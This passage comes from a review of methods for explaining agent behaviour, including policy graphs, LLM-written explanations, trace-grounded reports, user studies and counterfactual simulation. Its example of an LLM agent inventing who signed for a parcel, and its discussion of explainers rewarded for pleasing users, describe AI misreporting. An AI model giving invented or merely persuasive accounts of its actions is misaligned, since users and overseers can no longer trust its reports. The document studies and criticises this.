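2. For the action in question, follow the tree from the top and list the tests that lead to that action.
3. Give the list to a language model, here GPT-4, with a description of the environment and a few examples, and ask for a short explanation.

For the robot in the yard, the list might be "carrying a parcel: yes; barrier in corridor: yes". The language model can also draw inferences from what the list leaves out. In the researchers' simulation, a medic and an engineer search 20 rooms for victims, some of whom are under rubble. If the medic walks away from a victim and its list mentions only unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the medic puts exploration first.

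In their study, 32 participants each looked at ten situations and compared the generated explanation for each with one made by filling in templates from the same list and one written by a person. They significantly preferred the generated explanations to the templates, and did not prefer the human-written ones to the generated ones. Zhang, Guo and colleagues found the same with 40 participants in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023).

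In a new study with 29 participants, reported in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that participants this time significantly preferred human-written explanations to generated ones. With the generated explanations, participants still had about four times the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move as with no explanation. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants who read the human-written ones.

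The most instructive cases were moves that fit two strategies. An engineer heading east, for example, might be exploring or going to clear rubble. GPT-4 tended to assume that any agent would clear rubble as soon as it found it. When the engineer or medic was exploring first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of these cases if it had the decision rules. If it had only a sample of the agent's past moves, or no information about its past behaviour, it never identified the strategy and instead described what a sensible agent would do. Each figure rests on only 20 cases, but the gap is large.

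Participants in the 2025 study were not a reliable check on the explanations, since the errors they marked had no significant relation to the actual errors. Newer language models may make fewer mistakes, but that does not make readers better at finding the ones that remain.

### From a trace to a checked report

Counting and distilling both need an agent that faces similar situations many times, but an LLM agent may get a different request on every run. Vineis and colleagues (September 2026) therefore explain a single run from its trace.

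Suppose a receptionist asks an LLM agent, "Has the parcel for room 12 arrived, and who signed for it? Answer in one sentence." The agent searches the delivery log, which shows a delivery at 10:05 and no signature. It answers that the parcel arrived at 10:05 and that Ortiz signed for it. The framework would process this run as follows:

1. It converts the trace to a standard sequence of steps. Every observation gets one of six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. This keeps what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned.
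2. A language model splits the goal into requirements that one can check independently. Here they are whether the parcel arrived, who signed for it, and the limit of one sentence.
3. At each step, a language model proposes values for three variables for each requirement, with pointers to the entries in the trace that support them.
4. Ordinary code checks the pointers, discards proposals that lack a valid one, and gives each requirement a label.
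5. A language model turns the resulting report into an explanation of each step and a short summary. Its instructions allow it to mention only what is in the report.

The behaviour variable, β, records whether the agent acts as if it has settled the requirement, judging by its *next* action. The two evidence variables record whether the trace supports this. Internal evidence comes from the agent's own reflections and tool inputs, and external evidence from tool outputs and other feedback from the environment. Each variable is either open (0) or satisfied (1), which gives eight combinations. For the question of who signed, they would mean:

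| Behaviour | Internal | External | Label | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully grounded | Names Ortiz, as its notes and the log both do |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self grounded | Names Ortiz, as only its notes do |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally grounded | Names Ortiz, as only the log does |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine gap | Keeps looking, having found no name |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **Ungrounded** | Names Ortiz with no support in the trace |
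| 0 | 1 | 0 | **Missed internal evidence** | Keeps looking, though its notes give the name |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | **Missed external evidence** | Keeps looking, though the log gives the name |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | **Missed recognition** | Keeps looking, though both give the name |

The four labels in bold are mismatches between behaviour and evidence. The receptionist's answer about the signature is ungrounded, while the answer about the arrival is externally grounded.

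The central rule is that a variable x may count as satisfied for a requirement r only if there is something to point to:

x(r) = satisfied ⇒ supp_x(r) ≠ ∅

The set supp_x(r) contains the supporting entries in the trace. The pointer must lead to the agent's next action or the goal for behaviour, and to an observation of the right kind for evidence. A reader can check any claim in the report by looking up the entry behind it.

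Vineis and colleagues say that the framework does not judge whether the final answer is correct, and that a mismatch does not by itself prove a fault. An agent that finds the name and sensibly checks a second source could get the label "missed external evidence". An invented name could also avoid a mismatch label. If the agent had first written "Ortiz probably signed" in its notes and then relied on that, the label could be "self grounded", which is not a mismatch, even though the name would be just as invented.

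### Results on 548 traces

Vineis and colleagues built two agents, one that alternates reasoning with tool use (ReAct) and one that plans, acts and reflects in a loop (plan-and-act). Both agents answered 116 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that call for tools, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A third set of traces, for the same GAIA questions, came from another team's agent in a public collection called TRAIL.

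To measure the reports' accuracy, human annotators filled in the same structure by hand for 32 of the traces. The score is the share of requirements, over all steps, that a generated report got entirely right, so one wrong variable or pointer makes the whole requirement count as wrong. For comparison, the same language model received the trace and the empty structure and had to fill in everything at once.

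| Agent | Framework | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 0.644 | 0.046 |
| All | 0.816 | 0.061 |

The scoring is harsh and uses the framework's own categories, which may exaggerate the gap. But human raters also preferred the framework's finished explanations to those the language model wrote directly from the trace, rating their overall quality higher in 22 of 26 cases and the same in the other four. They judged all 32 of the framework's explanations at least partly faithful to the trace, and rejected 46% of the direct ones as unfaithful.

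Direct prompting also produced nothing for 93 of the 348 GAIA traces and 6 of the 200 HotpotQA traces after 20 attempts, partly because some traces were too long for the model. The framework did not fail on any of the traces.

A second language model rated explanations for the whole collection. Its ratings also favoured the framework, but they were lenient. It gave low ratings for overall quality to only 11 of the 33 explanations that people had rated poorly. It did much better on faithfulness when it could compare an explanation with the framework's report, identifying 14 of the 16 that people had judged unfaithful to the trace.

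The TRAIL traces are the best evidence of generality, because the framework had to handle records from an agent its designers did not build. But all three agents are LLM agents answering questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the framework would work on a Jason program or a learned driving controller.

### What the observer still has to supply

Explaining an agent without looking at its internals still requires good records. Vineis and colleagues' framework can explain only what the trace contains, and the published TRAIL traces mostly show the agent's reasoning, without explicit calls to external tools. This may be why the framework scored lowest on them. Policy graphs need less detail about each run but many more runs, especially to cover rare situations.

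Someone also has to choose the terms used to describe what happened. If the robot's observer had not recorded the barrier, the two mail-room states would become one, with 100 visits and an intention of 0.94. Driving into the yard would then lower the intention to 0.9, and all 20 trips through the yard would count as unintentional, including the 16 made for a good reason. The observer would see that something was wrong but would not know that the description lacked the barrier. Finding suitable terms is even harder when the agent takes camera images as input, or in a game like chess, where any manageable description leaves out essential information. Zhang and colleagues' decision trees also need structured inputs and can't work directly from images.

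A policy graph doesn't need a language model, and readers can trace every number in it to observed events. Vineis and colleagues use a language model to list the requirements, propose the evidence and write the account. The pointer rule constrains the claims about each requirement, but it can't show that the list is complete. In their experiments, the model drew up the whole list from the user's request before looking at the run. If it had left out the question of who signed for the parcel, the report would have had no entry for the invented signature.

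## Starting from the questions people ask

Someone has to decide what an explainer's answers should contain, whether it reads an agent's plans, its log or only its behaviour. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, think it is a mistake to leave this to the developer, who knows the agent best, because experts tend to build explanations that suit themselves. They argue that designers should start from what philosophy and psychology have found about how people explain things to each other.

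This is a strong form of the top-down approach. If the person asking determines how an explanation is designed, then a good explanation has to meet the same requirements for a Jason program, a planner or a neural network, and only the method of finding the information differs.

To see how common this was, Miller and colleagues checked 22 papers from a workshop's reading list, 17 of which were about explainable AI. Only one of the 17 based its algorithm on research on human explanation. Fourteen presented a method researchers could evaluate, and four of those used data from human behaviour in the evaluation. The sample was small, and user studies have since become more common.

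### Contrastive, selective and social

Miller (2017) sets out the argument in full in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on more than 250 publications. He concludes that human explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

Explanations are contrastive because people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they mention only the thing that happened. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, the answer that she was hot explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, which would also have cooled her down. Miller quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that a good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. For the delivery robot in the yard, the barrier meets this condition, but the goal of reaching room 12 doesn't, because the robot would have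 had the same goal in the corridor.

When people leave the alternative unsaid, Miller suggests defaulting to the normal case. The robot normally takes the corridor, so "why the yard?" would become "why the yard and not the corridor?"

Explanations are selective because events have more causes than people want to hear. One short story about a fatal car accident, used in psychology experiments, contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People tend to pick causes that are unusual, recent or intentional. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, they mention the faulty seals and not the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. They also choose an earlier cause over a recent one if someone brought the earlier one about on purpose. If a cleaner had put up the barrier to keep people off a wet floor, many people would want to hear about the cleaner, but the robot's log has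 no record of the cleaner.

Finally, explanations are social because they depend on what the explainer thinks the other person already knows. A receptionist who has just walked past the barrier doesn't need to hear about it, but may not know that the robot has a plan for the yard. Miller warns that an agent that explains every decision unprompted will become more distracting as its users learn how it behaves.

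Miller also reports that statistics make poor explanations unless they come with a cause. A student who asks why they got only 50% on an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. This is a problem for policy graphs, whose answers are probabilities.

None of these requirements refers to how the agent works inside. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies them to planners, which compute a sequence of actions from a model of the world. In its approach, model reconciliation, the person has their own model of the robot, and the explanation is meant to bring that model closer to the robot's own. The explanation is contrastive because it addresses any plans the person's model would allow, social because it depends on that model, and selective because it leaves out irrelevant details.

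In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Miller infers from this that people will expect explanations of artificial agents in the same terms they use for each other. BDI agents already use several of these terms, and planners are easy to describe in them.

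Other agents are harder to explain, so Miller proposes giving an agent a second, more abstract model of its own decision-making, used only for explanation. He accepts that this model may only approximate how the agent actually decides.

### Levels built up from the agent

In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) also treat explanation as a conversation that should serve the listener. But they point out that AI systems don't reason as people do. Most work from data, and it is difficult to extract a human-like explanation from that process. They therefore propose a "bottom-up constructivist approach", which bases the levels of explanation on the kinds of thing an agent's decision can depend on.

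They adapt the levels from research on animal behaviour. A vervet monkey that calls out when it sees a snake may simply be reacting, in which case the snake is the whole explanation. If the monkey calls because it believes a predator is near, an explanation has to include that belief. For the delivery robot, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the explanation refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
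| Reactive | The inputs the agent responded to | The camera picked up a barrier across the corridor |
| Disposition | The agent's own beliefs, goals or memories | The robot believed the corridor was blocked and wanted to reach room 12 |
| Social | What the agent thinks others believe or want | The robot stopped because it thought a visitor wanted to cross |
| Cultural | What the agent thinks others expect of it | The robot waited at the door because people expect it to let them through first |

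Each level builds on the ones before it. The delivery robot has no model of other people, so an explainer could truthfully give only the reactive and disposition explanations.

The difference between social and cultural explanations is subtle but has practical effects. A car that only predicts what other drivers want might give way to everyone and never get anywhere. To drive normally, it also has to consider that other drivers expect it to go when it has right of way.

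Dazeley and colleagues place most current work in explainable AI at the reactive level and consider BDI agents the most developed area at the disposition level. They don't expect every system to reach every level. For example, they consider it fairly meaningless to ask what an image classifier wanted, because it has no motivations of its own.

Psychology textbooks explain human behaviour from the top down, starting with social and cultural influences and turning to personal and then biological ones as needed. Dazeley and colleagues match questions about social or cultural influences to their social and cultural levels of explanation, personal questions to dispositions, and biological questions to reactions. A conversation can therefore start at the top even though the explainer builds its answers from the bottom up. This is a conceptual model that they have not implemented.

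### Where the two sides disagree

The levels that Dazeley and colleagues propose conflict less with Miller's argument than they say. Miller asks researchers to adopt one of the established models of levels "or some other sensible model", and doesn't require an agent to explain itself at every level. Levels based on what a decision depended on seem to qualify. Both Miller and Dazeley and colleagues also separate finding the causes of a decision from communicating them.

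The two proposals differ when an agent lacks what the question asks about, such as goals. Suppose a neural network steers the delivery robot, and someone asks what the robot was trying to do when it swerved. Under Miller's proposal, a separate model could answer in terms of goals, even if nothing in the network corresponds to them. Under Dazeley and colleagues' levels, a purely reactive controller gets a reactive explanation, such as which part of the camera image triggered the swerve. This explanation is less satisfying but contains fewer claims that could be false.

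The more serious disagreement is about persuasion. Miller writes that if an explanation is meant to create trust, convincing someone that a decision was correct could in some cases matter more than conveying its true cause. Dazeley and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for pleasing its users will learn to give explanations, true or not, that satisfy them.

As a remedy, Dazeley and colleagues propose a "meta-explanation", an account of how the agent produced its explanation. For the delivery robot, it might show the log entries that the explainer used and the rule for selecting them. They consider a meta-explanation truthful because learning and rewards don't influence it. But that is part of how they define it, and someone would still have to build a system that fits the definition. They also doubt that companies with something to hide would provide meta-explanations.

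Dazeley and colleagues have the better argument on persuasion. A building manager who asks why the robot keeps using the yard wants to know what to fix, and a convincing but false answer would waste their time.

### A scoresheet that names no architecture

The manager may have to say what explanations are needed before knowing how the robot works inside. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) provides a one-page form for this and for assessing existing systems. The form covers access to the code and the developers, the reliability of explanations, general information about the system, and the explanations it gives of particular decisions. It has boxes for concepts such as beliefs, goals and preferences, and for features and examples, which are more common in explanations of machine learning.

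One item, "veracity", covers whether explanations reflect the system's actual reasons. The person filling in the form rates their reliability as low or high and notes what the developers did to ensure it. An explainer that works directly from the delivery robot's plans and log would normally get a high rating. An explainer with a separate model of the robot would need testing. Winikoff and colleagues suggest looking for two situations in which the system acts differently but the explanation cites only factors present in both. "It wanted to deliver the parcel to room 12" cites a real goal but fails this test, because the robot has the same goal on mornings when it takes the corridor.

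The manager could use the item on concepts to require both beliefs and preferences. The delivery robot's original Jason program would meet only the requirement for beliefs, because it doesn't include the reason the robot prefers the corridor.

The manager could also specify types of question, such as "why not?", contrastive questions and "how to be?", which asks what would have to change to get a different result. For the robot in the yard, the answer to "how to be?" would be that someone has to remove the barrier.

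Winikoff and colleagues filled in the form for six very different systems. ChatGPT, asked to recommend activities for a trip, did surprisingly well on the range of questions it could answer, but the researchers found no information on whether its explanations gave its actual reasons. A service robot's planner, by contrast, kept a log that provided reliable reasons, but developers had to assemble the explanations by hand. Without a separate item for reliability, ChatGPT might have looked like the more explainable system.

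So far only its creators have used the form, and some details were hard to fit into it. For a group of learning agents, they had to interpret questions such as "when do the agents do this?" as versions of "how to be?". They also rated that system's explanations as reliable because they came from the agents' learned policy, although they describe likely behaviour rather than a particular run.

### Whether the goal is enough

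A scoresheet can record which concepts an explanation uses, but not which ones people find helpful. Several studies have tested this for BDI agents.

Broekens and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups of ten. Each group saw explanations for the same 11 actions of a pancake-making agent, but selected by a different rule: parent goal, enabling belief, or next goal or action. Participants rated how useful and natural the explanations were, then composed their own from the elements of the agent's goal-plan tree.

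The parent goal, the one above the action, did slightly better on average, but the best kind of explanation depended on the action, and for three of the actions the next goal worked better. A slight average difference between groups of ten is weak support for making the parent goal the default. The researchers' other conclusion, that every action needs at least one more element, has held up better.

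Wang and colleagues showed 33 students, doctoral researchers and faculty members a picture of a kitchen with a household robot. Participants read at least three of six scenarios in which the robot did something unexpected. In one, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is near the table, but goes to the dishwasher and opens it first. Participants rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5:

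| What the explanation contained | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

A key contextual factor is a condition that explains the robot's current plan, such as being unable to open the dishwasher while holding cups. For the delivery robot, it would be the barrier.

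The two studies used different goals, so the very low rating for the goal does not necessarily contradict Broekens and colleagues. Someone who has just told a robot to load the dishwasher learns nothing from hearing that this is its goal, which fits Miller's point that a good answer depends on what the listener already knows. Broekens and colleagues used the goal nearest to the action, which is more informative, and their participants never had to rate it alongside the other kinds of explanation.

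### When people want an explanation

Wang and colleagues also asked participants how surprised they were and whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point on the five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6. The analysis used 120 responses from only 33 people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

They turned this into a simple rule for BDI robots. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user expects next. If the next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. For example, the user of a delivery robot might at first expect it to drive into the corridor after picking up a parcel. The first time it heads for the yard instead, it explains why, and after that it goes there without explaining.

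The rule avoids the constant explanations that Miller warns about, and a robot can keep separate sets for different users. But the robot records only which action follows which, not why. If it used the yard on Monday because of a barrier and on Thursday because of a false camera reading, it would explain Monday's trip but not Thursday's, where an explanation might have revealed a fault.

### Preferences as reasons

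Winikoff and Sidorenko tested explanations that include valuings. Participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home, although they usually walk or cycle. They then rated and ranked five explanations made from four elements:

* **Beliefs.** A bicycle was not available, and money was.
* **A valuing.** The bus is faster than walking, and SAM believes that speed matters most to the user.
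* **A desire.** SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus.
* **A link.** SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus.

The researchers recruited mainly students and also advertised on social media. Their reported correlation between trust in SAM and trust in technology generally is based on 74 people.

People most preferred the explanation with beliefs and the valuing. The valuing alone and the combination of all four elements tied for second. The two explanations without a valuing, beliefs alone and beliefs with the desire, came last. Including the valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. Beliefs multiplied them by 2.3 and the desire by 1.7, while the link reduced them by 69%. The result for the link is hard to interpret because only the longest explanation contained it.

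Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single factor are too short. This seems right for beliefs and valuings, since people preferred the two together to either one alone. But people also preferred the valuing alone to a combination of beliefs and the desire, so the kind of factor matters as well as the number. Winikoff and Sidorenko did not test a desire alone, which is the closest match to Broekens and colleagues' default.

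The size of the effect probably depends partly on the scenario. The missing bicycle explains why SAM didn't suggest cycling, but the user could still have walked. Only the valuing explains why SAM chose the bus over walking, just as only a preference explains the delivery robot's choice of route when both routes are open.

### Testing contrastive explanations

Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. He recruited adults through the online platform Prolific and randomly assigned them to the three groups. They read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Software selected the factors in each explanation, and the English wording was written by hand.

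Of the 161 people who responded, Winikoff excluded 30 who failed at least one attention check and 27 who gave inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104. At the end, all 104 saw full and contrastive explanations side by side and said which they preferred.

| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | Preferred in two scenarios, less preferred in two, no significant difference in two |
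| Trust in the pancake robot (median, out of 5) | 3.5 against 3.0 |
| Trust in the drone (median, out of 5) | 3.67 against 3.17 |
| Perceived quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Perceived understanding | Higher in one scenario of six |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two scenarios of six |

The result for trust is the clearest because it appeared for both systems. The result for understanding is much weaker, since one modest difference in six separate tests could easily be due to chance.

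Preferences may have been mixed because some participants had a different alternative in mind from the one the explanation addressed. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation said why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that would also have been a reason to throw it. Participants who had wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at all got no answer. This supports Miller's account, in which a contrastive explanation is only useful if it addresses the alternative the listener has in mind. Winikoff recommends letting users name that alternative.

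Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got a full one. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence. They may also give people more to disagree with.

### What the studies show about the concepts

The studies support explaining an agent's actions by its beliefs about the situation and, where it had a real choice, by its valuings, such as preferences. Goals are less useful on their own, especially when the listener set them. This is inconvenient for bottom-up methods because BDI programs usually contain explicit goals but often no explicit preferences.

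There is much less evidence that beliefs, goals and valuings are the right concepts for every agent. These studies compared different selections of such concepts with each other, but none compared them with another vocabulary, such as feature scores or the frequencies in a policy graph. The argument for using beliefs, goals and valuings with all agents still rests mainly on psychological research about how people explain human behaviour.

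All participants also judged explanations of actions in simple, mostly domestic or rescue settings. Their ratings show what people like to read about an agent, which may differ from what a technician needs to repair one.

### Why a popular explanation may be false

The bystander's false explanation is that the delivery robot went through the yard to avoid the lunchtime crowd. This explanation is short, includes a contextual factor and gives a reason for not taking the corridor. It would probably score about as well as the true explanation in a survey like the one by Wang and colleagues, because participants who read about an imaginary robot can't check which explanation is true.

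People's preference for simple explanations is a further reason for caution. Miller describes experiments in which Tania Lombrozo told people about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. People tended to choose the single disease unless the figures they had seen made the combination much more likely. Designing an explainer to get high ratings could therefore lead it to leave out causes that mattered.

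Knowing a lot about a system doesn't fully protect against plausible errors either. Dazeley and colleagues discuss a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, and give examples of how such a car might explain itself. It might say that it failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, wanted to stay in its lane for an exit, or believed that the person was giving way. These are all reasonable guesses, but the preliminary investigation found that the car had detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact. At 1.3 seconds, it determined that it needed to brake hard, but its emergency braking was not enabled.

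Trust is also a poor measure of whether an explanation is true. Winikoff describes the systems in his study as trustworthy, so more trust in them was appropriate. But if the delivery robot had mistaken a shadow for a barrier, a good explanation should make people trust its camera less. That explanation would count as a failure in a study that measured only trust.

Testing what people learn is more informative. Miller describes a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who varied how correct and how complete the explanations of a song recommender were, then measured how well participants understood the recommender. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the most accurate understanding, but required more effort. Even this kind of test can fail to show that someone believes a false reason, depending on the cases it includes. If someone puts up the barrier every day at noon,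 a receptionist who wrongly thinks the robot is avoiding the lunchtime crowd will still predict its route correctly every time.

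## Why interactive behaviour is hard to explain from its parts

An explanation built from an agent's beliefs, goals and plans can be true at every step and still fail to explain why an encounter with another agent went the way it did. This is the main objection to bottom-up explanation, and it can apply even to simple systems.

### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two delivery robots meet head-on in a corridor. One can drive around the other if the other stands still, but there isn't room for both to pull out at once. Both are programmed to stop, wait two seconds, then try to pass, so they pull out at the same time, block each other, and repeat the cycle.

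The BDI explainers could answer questions about either robot. The robot stopped because it believed another robot was in its way, and it moved again because it had waited two seconds and still had a parcel to deliver. These reasons are true of both robots in every round, but they don't explain why the robots are still there ten minutes later. Dennis and Oren's dialogue wouldn't help someone who already knows the plan, because that person's account and the robot's would agree at every step.

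The robots stay stuck because their waiting times are equal. Neither program shows this on its own, and a programmer who read only one would find nothing wrong with it. If just one robot waited three seconds, the other would get past on the first attempt.

Now suppose that each robot picks one of four waiting times at random in every round, and that the robot with the longer time stays put when it sees the other one move. Four of the 16 combinations are ties, so the robots block each other with probability 1/4. The average number of rounds until one gets past is

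1 / (1 − 1/4) = 4/3

and the chance that they are still stuck after three rounds is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64.

The random version also shows how little one can learn from either robot alone. Whatever waiting time robot A picks, the chance of a tie is 1/4, and the same is true for robot B. Each robot's waiting time is therefore statistically unrelated to whether the robots block each other, which depends only on how the two times compare.

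### Five reasons why the parts may not be enough

**There may be no single decision to explain.** Neither robot decides to stay stuck. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) points out that an agent reaches a state only because of what it did in the state before, so a mistake can cause harm much later. Chaduvula and colleagues found that LLM agents lost track of their task's state 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones, and that runs with this problem were 49% less likely to succeed. For example, an agent that records a booking incorrectly may later make a decision that would be sensible if the record were correct.

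**An agent may act because of what others do and what it believes about them.** *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that joins a busy road without giving way. It does so because another driver has stopped, which makes sense only if that driver is letting it in. The car's goal of saving time doesn't explain why it moved when it did, because the goal was the same a moment earlier. An explanation at the social level of Dazeley and colleagues would include the car's prediction about the other driver, but not whether the prediction was right.

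**Several goals may compete.** According to Montese, methods that explain behaviour by its purpose assume that an agent has one goal or several independent ones. But pursuing one goal can help or hinder another. The robots in the corridor have to deliver on time and avoid collisions. If one of them only had to avoid collisions, it would stay put and the other would get past, so the standoff occurs only when both robots have both goals.

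**Several components may jointly cause a behaviour.** A robot's camera software, planner and wheel controller can all contribute to one swerve, so explaining only one of them doesn't fully explain the swerve. The architectures for mixed components described earlier are attempts to deal with this problem.

The number of possible histories grows with every exchange. If each of two robots can wait, advance or back up, one round can go in nine ways, five rounds in 9⁵ = 59,049, and ten rounds in about 3.5 billion. Someone who asks why events took one course and not another is asking about this whole set. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a causal model written in advance to cover everything that might influence everything else may become too large to handle and may need frequent recomputing as the situation changes.

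### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), slightly revises the preliminary figures that Dazeley and colleagues used and gives a much fuller account of why the car did not brake.

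The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then changed its classification of her again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying put |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying put |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
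| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately staying put and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying put |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying put, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As a result, it never detected that the woman was crossing the road, although it tracked her until the crash. It also never classified her as a pedestrian.

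At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. During the delay, either the software was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator to take over, but the software didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun.

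When the second was up, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have been a backup, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising operators poorly and doing too little to prevent "automation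 complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

Explaining each component separately could have produced true answers to "why didn't the car brake?". The prediction software had not predicted that the woman would enter the car's path. The emergency software held off braking in case of a false alarm, and later determined that braking could not prevent the collision. But these answers leave out that the car did not brake because the operator was supposed to step in, and that operators are less likely to be ready to do so when they supervise a car that seldom needs help.

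Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. If that is right, the most useful explanation concerns how the original software tracked her in the first second or so, well before it had to decide whether to brake in an emergency.

### Simulating what else could have happened

One way to find causes that lie between agents is to rerun an encounter with changes. Gyevnar and colleagues do this with CEMA, a method that needs a model able to simulate all the agents forward in time. When someone asks why a self-driving car changed lanes, CEMA takes three steps:

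1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 ways in which events could have continued. The car changes lanes in some of them and not in others.
3. It compares the two groups.

The comparison gives two kinds of explanation. To find the purpose of the action, CEMA takes each quantity that matters to the car's planner, such as travel time or collisions, and calculates

effect = average when the car changes lanes − average when it does not

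CEMA treats the quantity with the largest effect as the main purpose. To find outside causes, it uses simple features, such as "slower than us" or "turns right", to describe what the other vehicles do in each simulation. It then fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict from these features whether the car changes lanes. The features with the most weight are treated as the main causes.

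In one scenario, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down. CEMA explained that changing lanes would shorten the trip because the other car was going to turn right and would therefore be slower. Debrief used a similar idea in 1994 by deleting facts from a simulated pilot's memory, but CEMA varies how the whole encounter unfolds.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four driving scenarios, and the causes it selected agreed with explanations written by experts. Two of CEMA's authors also co-wrote the earlier paper that those explanations came from, so this is a weaker test than it sounds. A stronger result is that CEMA still found the same main causes when the scenario above had 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of which had no influence on the car.

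They also ran two surveys. In one, 54 people wrote their own explanations of the car's behaviour. In the other, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. When people weren't told which explanations came from CEMA, they rated the human ones about 0.2 points lower, a significant difference. When they were told, they did not rate CEMA's significantly lower than the human ones. People who had seen the explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more than people who had not, but trust remained low.

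CEMA would have trouble explaining the standoff between the two robots in the corridor. Since both always wait two seconds, every simulation would end in the same standoff, leaving nothing to compare. Gyevnar and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem because their planner gave some possible behaviour of other drivers almost no chance. They raised those probabilities so that the simulations would include it. One could similarly vary the robots' waiting times, but each robot's time, taken alone, would be unrelated to the standoff, as the arithmetic above shows. CEMA would find the cause only if someone had already listed "both robots wait equally long" as a feature. This is possible, since its driving features include comparisons such as relative speed.

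The simulations also depend on the model of other drivers, and in these experiments CEMA used the car's own predictions of what they would do. This is reasonable for explaining why the car acted, because it acted on those predictions, but less reliable for explaining how an encounter turned out if the predictions were wrong.

### Letting a language model question the simulator

AXIS, the successor to CEMA, doesn't need anyone to list the possible causes in advance. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnar, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model selects what to simulate. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, make one act differently from a certain time, or query what one was doing. After each result, it drafts an explanation, then either makes another query or stops, for up to ten rounds. It used about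 five on average.

For the two robots, the language model could run the simulator with one of them waiting three seconds, and the other would get past. Changing the other robot's waiting time would work just as well. The language model would still have to infer that the equality of the two times is what matters.

The researchers tested AXIS with five language models in ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. In two scenarios another driver behaved irrationally, and in three some vehicles were hidden from view. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated how well each explanation agreed with an expert's, from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to choose the car's goal and its next action from four options:

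| Language model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Right goal, alone → with AXIS | Right next action, alone → with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
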